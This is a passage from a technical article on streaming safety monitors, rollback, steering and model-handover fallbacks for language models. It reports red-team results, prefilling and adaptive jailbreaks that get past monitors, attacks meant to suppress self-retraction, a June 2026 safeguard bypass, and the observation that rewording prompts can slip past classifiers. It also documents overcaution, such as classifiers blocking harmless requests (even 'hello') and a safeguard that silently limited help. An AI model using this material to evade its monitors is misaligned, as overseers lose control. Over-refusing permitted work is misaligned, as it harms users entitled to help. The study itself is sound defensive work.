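The probe's training also reduces false positives. Each label applies to a whole exchange, so two exchanges can share a harmless opening but have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening toward 50 percent, which is a reasonable forecast but a poor reason to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues gave little weight in training to tokens that the probe scored as harmless, so it could score the opening as safe with little penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm. The probe therefore detects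 harm already in the text more than it predicts harm to come, so it may react later.

### Do benchmarks predict performance against people who adapt?

Benchmarks for streaming monitors mostly replay recorded responses, but real attackers can try again after a refusal. A monitor will therefore probably have lower recall in real use than on the benchmark.

A monitor's results can vary a lot between fixed tests. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 92 percent of harmful responses within two sentences on one benchmark and 37 percent on another. The ranking of monitors can also change. The largest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 92.1 percent of the 813 unsafe responses, and the smallest caught 90.4 percent. But when Wang and colleagues used four known jailbreak methods against GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded more often with the largest version as the monitor (24 percent)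 than with the smallest (17 percent).

Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested their systems against people who were trying to beat them. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system of the older type. They made about 198,000 queries to the new system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions.

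This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the older system's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average. Assuming discoveries are independent, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time even if the new system were no better. The testers also made fewer queries to the new system than to the older one.

Attacks that get past a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science test using two attacks of a kind that had worked against the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and to 49 percent with the other. They take the gap between these two scores as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that damage the answers less.

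The outcome also depends on who does the testing. No one in Anthropic's paid testing program found a method that worked on all eight questions against a two-stage version that preceded the final system. Experts outside the program did find such methods, using considerable effort and automated tools.

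## What can take over in the middle of a response?

When a monitor raises an alarm partway through a response, the system can end the response, replace part of it or influence what comes next. A language model can therefore have several fallbacks, unlike an F-16, which has one. Engineers can fully check only the simplest of these fallbacks in advance.

| Fallback | What the system has to trust | What engineers can verify in advance | Text already released |
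|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The monitor and the code that ends the response | The code | Stays with the user, perhaps cut off in mid-sentence |
| Append a fixed refusal | The monitor, the code and the refusal | The code and the wording | Stays, followed by the refusal |
| Delete everything and restart | The monitor and whatever writes the new response | Everything if the new response is a fixed text, otherwise only the deletion | May vanish from the screen, but the user may have read or copied it |
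| Roll back part of the way | The monitor, the text before the rollback point and the model that continues from there | The deletion | Stays, and the new text has to follow on from it |
| Steer the next tokens | The score that guides the steering, and the model | The steering rule, but not the score | Stays |

### The cost of stopping

Stopping works for a password or dangerous instructions, but not when the response has already given a dose and hasn't yet stated the daily maximum. Its main drawback is that every false alarm ends a harmless answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SafeSpec* with the language model Qwen3-32B and seven jailbreak methods. Without a defense, 65 percent of the attacks succeeded. When the system ended the response at the first alarm, 1 percent succeeded, but the system also refused 73 percent of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusals.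 With the same monitor, a system that rolled back and tried again let 7 percent of attacks through and refused 10 percent of the harmless requests.

The second attempt therefore let through many harmless answers and a few attacks. How often stopping a response inconveniences ordinary users depends on the monitor. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers flagged about 5 in 10,000 ordinary exchanges, and at that rate a plain refusal bothers few people. Xu and colleagues tested requests that easily trigger false positives, so their 73 percent figure is far above what ordinary users would experience.

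### Why a model continues harmful text

A fallback that lets the model keep writing has to counteract the influence of the text already written. Language models learn from documents in which each sentence usually fits the ones before it, so a harmful beginning makes a harmful continuation more likely.

Safety training helps less here than one might expect. Qi and co-authors reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Sel, Li and colleagues explain in *BSAFE* (2025) that a model may learn little more than to open with a refusal. If the response instead begins with "Sure, I can help with that!", the model tends to go on helping.

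In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the response and the model continues from there. Sel, Li and colleagues tried this on four small models with 300 harmful requests. Versions trained to follow instructions wrote unsafe continuations in 61 to 77 percent of cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a later study by Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), found the same weakness deeper in the response. Five models gave harmful answers to 24 to 28 percent of harmful requests, and to 68 to 81 percent when the attack placed malicious text after a harmless beginning.

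As a remedy, Qi and co-authors trained models on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This teaches the model to change course in the middle of a response, and later methods build on the same idea.

### Models that retract their own text

Yiming Zhang and co-authors (2024) gave the model a special reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. When the model produces this token, software discards the response so far and the model starts again. The training examples are harmful partial responses followed by the reset token and a refusal. The model isn't trained to predict the harmful text, so it learns to abandon such text without learning to write it.

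Resetting suits a request that the model should have refused from the start, but it discards useful work if the model has written pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. BSAFE replaces only the harmful passage. The model produces a token that signals a correction, repeats the harmful passage to mark it for removal, and then writes a harmless version. Each safety rule has its own tokens, so an operator can make one kind of correction less frequent, for example for a medical researcher who needs medical information. In the prefilling test, BSAFE reduced unsafe continuations to between 5 and 6.3 percent.

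BSAFE also takes time to repeat the harmful passage, and its training data lowered the quality of ordinary answers. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues had another model compare answers, it preferred the standard model's 72 percent of the time. They therefore built new training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers, which also shows the model exactly what to delete and how to continue. With this data, BSAFE's answers were about as good as the standard model's.

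In their own method, the model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. Software removes those tokens from a small buffer, and the response continues. This saves about 70 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE. After training on examples, the model practices on its own responses, and a second model, the critic, determines the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
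| Writes a safe response without retracting anything | +1 |
| Retracts a harmful passage and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracts a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Retracts a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Writes harmful text and leaves it in place | −1 |

The trained models gave harmful answers to only 1 to 2 percent of harmful requests, and to 3 to 7 percent when the attack placed malicious text in the middle. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. With a mediocre critic, which judged only 82 percent of a set of test examples correctly, the rate for harmful requests was still 2 to 4 percent.

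However, a model earns the same reward for retracting harmful text as for never writing it. When the researchers blocked one trained model from retracting, attack success rose from 1 to 18 percent, compared with 24 percent before this training. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraction, and the model depended on it much as Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft agents came to depend on their safeguard.

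In Simplex terms, such a model is the primary controller, the monitor and the fallback, and only the software that deletes the tokens is separate. This loses the separation that Simplex relies on, because an input that leads the model to write harmful text may also keep it from retracting that text.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues tested one such attack, which automatically searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. They extended the search to find strings that would also suppress retractions. The attack succeeded only 4.7 percent of the time on one benchmark and 4.3 percent on another, the same rates as without the extension. This is good evidence that self-retraction resists that method of attack, but it does not restore the separation between the model and its monitor. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can block the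 special tokens, and a developer who retrains the model has to test its retractions again. Self-retraction is better understood as an improvement to the primary controller, which still needs a monitor outside it.

### Rollback under a separate monitor

Hu and colleagues' buffer design has such a monitor, and its rollback also removes the deleted tokens from the language model's internal state. Sel, Keshava and colleagues' software deletes text only from the user's view, so their model keeps generating with the harmful passage in its prefix.

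Hu and colleagues compared several ways of writing the replacement. One of them, contrastive decoding, lowers the probability of tokens that a deliberately unsafe model favors. When they applied it at full strength to every token, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.3 to 6.6 percent, but the answers almost never won a comparison with GPT-4o's. When they used it only after a rollback, 4.6 percent of responses were harmful and the answers won about half of the comparisons.

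Their own method, introspection, has the model criticize what it has just written, starting with the words "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism fills the buffer and becomes part of the response, so a user might read the first step of some instructions, then an apology and a refusal. With this method, 4.5 percent of responses were harmful, and the answers won 56 percent of the comparisons. Here the monitor is separate from the primary controller, but the fallback is the same language model with a different prompt, and nobody has verified what it will write.

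Whether rollback works also depends on how far back the system goes. If harmful text has already left the buffer when the guard model detects it, the replacement has to continue from a harmful prefix.

SafeSpec goes back one passage at a time. It builds on a technique for faster generation in which a small model drafts each passage and a large model checks it. In one of the tests, the small model had 1.7 billion parameters and the large one 32 billion. Xu and colleagues added a classifier that reads the large model's activations at the end of each passage and gives it a safety score. If the score is too low, the system does the following:

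1. It deletes the passage.
2. It inserts a reminder to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to refuse.
3. The small model writes 20 alternative passages.
4. The system continues with the one that has the highest safety score.

The case for many alternatives is that a jailbreak makes safe continuations rare but seldom impossible. If a single alternative is safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent alternatives is safe is

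1 − (1 − p)^K

With 20 alternatives, this is 18 percent for p = 0.01, 64 percent for p = 0.05 and 99 percent for p = 0.2. The reminder is meant to raise p. Xu and colleagues tested each part separately:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-32B | Attacks that succeeded, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 51% |
| 20 alternatives, no reminder | 44% | 45% |
| Reminder, one alternative | 27% | 16% |
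| Reminder and 20 alternatives | 7% | 7% |

Without the reminder, even 20 new attempts helped little, because the jailbreak request and all the earlier text were still in the prefix. The safety check slowed generation only slightly: on ordinary mathematics and science questions, SafeSpec was 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone, compared with 2.14 times for the same technique without the check.

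Every alternative also gives the classifier another chance to approve something harmful, and picking the highest score favors passages it scores too highly. SafeSpec stops intervening after a set number of retries to avoid looping forever. At that point, a Simplex design would need a fallback that works regardless of how the model behaves, which could be a fixed refusal.

*RBCBF*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses the repeated violations or poor answers that rollback often leads to under attack. It treats a violation as the result of risk that builds up along the prefix, and uses that buildup to choose where to intervene. It then combines rollback with steering by using a barrier function to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens.

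### Filtering tokens with a barrier function

Steering is the text equivalent of the barrier-function filter that brakes a car gradually without replacing the primary controller. The car's safety score h followed from physics, but researchers have to find a comparable score for text.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, used a classifier that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. Their h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so it is above zero when the text reads as mainly positive. Before the model picks a token, the filter computes h for the text with each likely token added. It allows the token only if h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now). The following example uses invented scores for a restaurant review that currently has h = 0.5 and continues after "The food was":

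| Next word | New h | γ = 0.3 (at least 0.35) | γ = 0.8 (at least 0.10) | γ = 1 (at least 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.80 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| fine | 0.20 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| cheap | 0.05 | Block | Block | Allow |
| awful | −0.70 | Block | Block | Block |

The filter resembles constrained decoding but uses a learned score instead of an exact rule. A similar proof shows that h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above and an allowed token always exists.

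Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, also prove that the filter makes the smallest possible change. They measure change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let P be the model's original probabilities, P(A) the total probability of the allowed tokens, and P_A the original probabilities of those tokens scaled up to add to 1. For any probabilities Q that use only allowed tokens,

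D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_A) − ln P(A)

The last term is the same for every Q, and D(Q‖P_A) has its minimum, zero, when Q equals P_A. The best filter therefore sets the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero and scales up the rest. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 80 percent, the smallest possible change is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

Both results are about h, which comes from a classifier of positive tone. The classifier was trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue warn that it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". Even a perfect measure of positive tone would not measure harm, since a cheerful explanation of how to make a poison could pass at every token. The filter can also be too strict, because some sentences sound negative before they turn into a compliment, so the 2025 paper adds a version that looks several tokens ahead.

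### Forecasting harm from activations

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses a forecast as the score. Reachability analysis works backward from a set of failures to find every state that leads to them. Here, a failure is a text that a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets rates as more likely offensive than not. The paper defines ℓ as 0.5 minus the estimated probability that the text is offensive, so a failure has ℓ ≤ 0. The value V of a state is the lowest ℓ that the rest of the response will reach.

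If ℓ after five successive tokens is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, then V is −0.3 for the first four tokens and 0.1 for the last. A monitor that used the true V would raise the alarm at the first token, three tokens before the offensive one. In practice, nobody knows the rest of the response in advance, so Karnik and Bansal trained a neural network to estimate V from the language model's activations for the latest token. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to those activations and keeps the one with the highest estimated V.

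Like StreamGuard's score, this estimate predicts how the response would continue without intervention. It doesn't account for what the system could still prevent, so the filter may act earlier than it has to. Karnik and Bansal also assume that the model always picks its most likely token, whereas chat services usually sample.

The more cautious of the two versions forecast offensive text 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. With Llama 2 7B, it flagged 98 percent of unsafe responses but also 25 percent of safe ones. Steering made 54 to 85 percent of otherwise unsafe responses safe, depending on the language model.

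The same tweet classifier was used to provide the training signal and to judge which responses were safe, so these figures show mainly that the method can raise this classifier's score. A higher score does not guarantee a sensible response. In one example, in place of a disturbing passage about sexual violence, the steered model asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but makes no sense. Karnik and Bansal themselves list reduced coherence and reliance on an offensive-language classifier among the method's limitations.

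### Barriers learned from examples of harm

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train the barrier on examples of harmful and harmless responses, which brings the score closer to what developers care about. Their method, BarrierSteer, uses small neural networks that read the model's activations and output a number b, which should be at least zero for safe states. Several barriers can cover different kinds of harm, and the method merges them into one:

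B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …)

B is a smooth approximation of the smallest b and never exceeds it, so all the barriers are satisfied whenever B ≥ 0. With κ = 100, barriers of 0.10 and 0.30 give B ≈ 0.10. Two barriers of 0.005 give B ≈ −0.002, so the merged barrier can trigger steering even though both barriers are satisfied.

When B is negative, the method uses a direct formula to compute the smallest correction to the activations that meets the barrier condition. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per steered token. The closest earlier method, which searches for a correction step by step, took 140 to 191 milliseconds.

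Tran and colleagues prove that safe activations stay safe locally and that unsafe ones move toward the safe set. The proof assumes that the correction directly controls how activations change from one token to the next. In a real network, processing each new token also changes the activations, so the method has to check them again at every token. The researchers state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety, and that it covers activations, not the generated text.

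They trained the barriers with nine known attack methods and tested them on new harmful requests, first with the same nine methods and then with an adaptive attack optimized against the defended model.

| Model | Success of the nine known attacks, without → with steering | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% |
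| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% |

Gemma resisted all the known attacks, but more than half of the adaptive attacks worked. Either the barrier rated harmful states as safe or the corrections were too weak. Making the corrections a hundred times as strong for Qwen2 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 percent, but the model then refused 77 percent of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 percent. Even corrections at the default strength lowered Qwen2's score on a mathematics test from 25 to 13 percent, although the other three models lost little.

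### Keeping a margin from the boundary

More rigorous work replaces the network itself with a mathematical model. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada proved in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) that controlling only the first token can be enough to enforce a barrier. Their method adds one token to the front of every prompt and uses it as the control input, according to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026). Under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier then works as a barrier function for almost every choice of the network's weights.

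That filter keeps the toxicity score below a threshold but lets it come arbitrarily close, so a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin ε. Here h is the threshold minus the toxicity score, and the filter must keep h above ε. It does this with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit near the margin, such as

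V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.4 at h = 0.3 to 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. Singh and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting states, h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target. The proof applies only while the state stays in a region where the control works and the assumptions have been checked.

It also treats the layers of the network as continuous time, with a fixed number of tokens, so the path it keeps safe is the computation that leads to the next token, not the growing response. The mathematical model leaves out the separate layers, limited numerical precision and random sampling of real networks. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this model and the toxicity score, not to the behavior of a deployed language model.

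The researchers tested the filter on a miniature network with two tokens. In 150 trials, the typical closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier filter, but the control effort was 56 times as high. The toxicity score never crossed the threshold, but in 1.3 percent of the trials it entered the margin, which the theorem rules out when the control is updated continuously. They suspect this happened because the computer updated the control in steps, which leaves the same kind of gap between checks that forces a car's switch to act early.

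A margin can make up for an error of known size. Singh and colleagues consider a toxicity classifier that is not smooth enough for their mathematics, so their filter uses a smooth substitute. If the two scores never differ by more than η, a margin of ε on the substitute leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the original. For example, if the margin is 0.1 and the scores differ by at most 0.03, at least 0.07 remains. If someone could show that the score is never wrong about harm by more than a known amount, the same subtraction would turn a guarantee about the score into a guarantee about harm. Engineers can find such a limit for a car's brakes and speedometer by measuring them, but nobody has one for harmful text. A classifier could rate a politely worded recipe for a poison as clearly nontoxic.

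## How do deployed systems hand requests to a less capable model?

Rollback and steering rely on the original language model to produce the output that follows. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put another kind of fallback into wide use, in which a second, less capable model answers requests that a classifier flags. The user still gets an answer, and the company keeps its strongest model out of areas where it fears misuse.

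### OpenAI's rerouting of flagged accounts

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at cybersecurity tasks.

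Monitors can receive the same text from users with different intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to attack it. To get information that the text lacks, OpenAI let users verify their identity and regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Reverse switching, the return to the more capable model, therefore required a person to act, as in the original Simplex architecture.

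OpenAI at first checked whole accounts and planned to move to checking single requests in most cases. Account-level monitoring can detect a task that someone has split across several conversations, such as the keylogger in three harmless pieces. However, a false positive at the account level affects all of a user's work, including work unrelated to security.

Later designs rely less on automatic rerouting. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI holds some responses back until they pass an additional automated check. While waiting, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model without this check. OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently. If an account sends many risky requests, the check may temporarily apply to everything it sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models.

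The rules differ for companies that use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that lets other programs send requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which also covers the newer GPT-6 Cyber, describes errors and temporary loss of access rather than a switch to a weaker model. For some customers, an error can stop a streamed response partway through.

### Which requests Anthropic's models hand over

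Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organizations. Anthropic says that at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 took over whenever a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one.

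Anthropic has since changed both the categories and the fallback models. The table below combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The Fable column covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the last of which came out in November 2026.

| Flagged request | Fable models | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
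| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both medical and military uses, such as virology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No handover |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No handover |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a document the user has never opened can trigger a handover.

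### One request through Anthropic's system

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5.1 why a program crashes, and the response moves from fixing the crash to exploiting it. A classifier flags the response after 300 tokens. In Anthropic's own apps, model switching is on by default. A developer who uses the API has to request it, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens then:

1. Fable 5.1 stops. The type of violation, here cybersecurity, determines which model takes over.
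2. If the response is streaming, a marker records the handover, and Opus 4.8 continues from the 300 tokens. It receives the visible text but not Fable's internal reasoning or its calls to tools.
3. If the response is not streaming, the software leaves out the 300 tokens. Opus 4.8 answers the original request without seeing them.
4. If Opus 4.8 also declines, or has no capacity, the programmer gets a refusal.
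5. For about an hour, the system sends later turns of the conversation directly to Opus 4.8.

Steps 2 and 3 give the fallback different starting states. With streaming, the programmer has already received some text, so Opus 4.8 has to start from a prefix that set off the alarm. Without streaming, the software holds the whole response in a buffer and can go back to the state before the response began.

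Starting afresh is probably safer than continuing from the partial text. Sel, Li and colleagues found that models often continue a harmful response that an attacker has begun. Opus 4.8 might likewise refuse to write an exploit from scratch but finish one that is half written, though its own safety systems may catch this. Continuing also lets the weaker model build on the stronger one's work. However, starting afresh means the user sees nothing until the response is complete.

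Step 5, known as sticky routing, is a rule for reverse switching. A car can get out of danger by braking, but a flagged request stays in the conversation's prefix. If control returned to Fable at the next turn, the classifier would probably flag the conversation again, and control would switch back and forth between the two models, a problem known as chatter. Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is that each of these attempts would use computation and end in another refusal.

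To recognize the conversation, the system stores a hash, a short code computed from the prefix, and the name of the model that answered. The same prefix always gives the same code, so the system doesn't need to store the messages. Fable gets the request again when the hour is over, or if the programmer edits an earlier message so that the code no longer matches. The classifiers check Fable's new attempt too, so neither case removes a safeguard, and the return rule mainly affects cost and quality. For example, a harmless question on another topic may go to the weaker model just because it comes 20 minutes after the flagged one.

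An attacker can try again by editing a message or starting a new conversation, and the classifier might miss one of the attempts. To make retrying expensive, Anthropic charges for requests about biology, frontier language models and the extraction of reasoning even when it refuses them before any output. It chose these categories because their false-positive rates are low, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifier still has a higher false-positive rate.

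In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back by hand.

The refusal in step 4 is a second fallback. It needs no spare capacity on another model, and it is safe when stopping the response is enough to satisfy the rule. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model, because otherwise handovers turn into refusals when traffic is heavy. Waymo's remote staff also ran short of capacity during the San Francisco power cut. A faulty classifier update could overload the fallback model in the same way by flagging thousands of harmless requests within minutes.

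Only a classifier's decision triggers the handover. If Fable itself is overloaded, the developer gets an error, even if Opus 4.8 is free.

### The safety margin and its cost

At launch, fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, according to Anthropic. In an earlier trial, Anthropic's two-stage classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, but the two rates are not directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and the flags were independent, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of exchanges.

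Many of these fallbacks were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A weak jailbreak may then get a request past the classifiers, but only one from within this margin, which gives an attacker little. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

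Nobody can calculate how far a new jailbreak will shift a classifier's output, so Anthropic can't calculate the margin it needs as engineers can for a braking car. It instead sets the margin by deciding how much risk to accept, and has adjusted it several times.

The rate averages 5 percent but varies widely between users. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation, who reported that Fable 5 handed over on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that its fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100 percent. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line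 work, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Anthropic's own results for the next version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks include physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributes Fable's lower score to tasks on which cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may explain part of the difference.

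In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. If the mix of requests did not change, at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were for requests that Fable may now answer, such as questions about lab results or symptoms.

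The reduction doesn't show how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on research with both good and bad uses, but gave no rate. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still goes to the fallback model.

OpenAI's monitors also produced false positives. OpenAI acknowledged that they might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, but expected them to affect only a very small portion of traffic. A bug reportedly caused some early flags. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) advises affected users to report the mistake, check which model is answering and reword any security terms in recent prompts. Rewording may help honest users, but attackers can do it too.

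### The bypass of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

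Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the bypass reached only into the safety margin. The monitor missed something it was meant to block, but this gave an attacker only what other models already offered.

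Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The improvement covers one known technique, and the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of this increase. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

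Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September, produced 60 percent fewer false positives than before, as paddo notes. The change included a new rule that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have.

### Disputes over whether users were told

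OpenAI began rerouting users before every version of Codex could notify them. At first, only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice. Users of other versions could find the name of the responding model in the request logs. One user complained that "your choice is not really your choice". According to a message in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, users who were already being rerouted would get notifications.

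Anthropic promised at launch to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5. But Fable 5 also had a safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize".

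Notifying users of the switch weakens security, because attackers learn that the classifier flagged their request and can try another wording. But without a notice, honest users cannot tell why an answer is poor, and testers may publish one model's results under another model's name. Anthropic's apps now show a notice and label each response with the model that wrote it.

Developers who use the API have to check for a handover in two ways. When a handover happens mid-stream, the message has already started under the requested model's name, so a program has to read the marker to learn that another model took over. Later turns with sticky routing have no marker, because no model has declined anything, and the program has to check the name of the responding model instead.

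### The argument from lower capability

The handover resembles Simplex, with Fable as the primary controller, the classifiers as the monitor, and an Opus model as the fallback. But Opus 4.8 is another large neural network and is not simple like the F-16's pull-up. Nobody has identified a set of prefixes from which it has been proved to give safe answers, so the system has no known recovery region.

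The safety case rests instead on a comparison with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 argues that the classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of hacking ability, so the user got Opus 4.8's performance on those tests. Fable 5.1 therefore gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, which they could already use.

A test with the Firefox browser indicates how much this matters. The models received known crashes in an old version and had to turn them into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* gives the same figure for the model behind Fable 5 and 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8, apparently from the same test. If the classifiers miss a share m of harmful requests, and the fallback answers the rest, an attacker's success rate on such tasks is

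m × 88.4% + (1 − m) × 8.8%

With m = 1 percent, this is 9.6 percent, only 0.8 percentage points above what Opus 4.8 achieves alone. The formula assumes one attempt per task.

This argument has advantages over a promise that the fallback is safe. Developers can test it by giving both models the same tasks, without having to predict every answer. It holds even if Opus 4.8 complies with every flagged request, as long as the attacker could have asked Opus 4.8 directly. False positives also do less harm, because a student with a harmless biology question gets a good answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic can therefore use a more sensitive monitor and a wider margin than if every alarm ended the response.

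### A baseline that rises

The comparison is only as reassuring as the model on the other side of it. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4 percent of the Firefox trials. If Anthropic used it as the fallback for hacking requests, the formula would give these results:

| Harmful requests missed | Success with Opus 4.8 as fallback | Added by Fable 5 | Success with Opus 5 as fallback | Added by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
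| 0% | 8.8% | 0 points | 52.4% | 0 points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.8 points | 52.8% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 16.8% | 8.0 points | 56.0% | 3.6 points |

A stronger fallback makes the new model's added risk look smaller, although attackers succeed more often. A company could repeat this comparison with every release and never find a large increase, even as the total risk kept growing. Models from other companies also raise the baseline.

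Anthropic has limited this problem in cybersecurity by keeping Opus 4.8 as the fallback, even for Opus 5. In biology, it has moved the fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic defends this by pointing out that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. This again compares the fallback only with the stronger model, but deciding whether Opus 5's own help is acceptable requires a fixed limit on dangerous capability.

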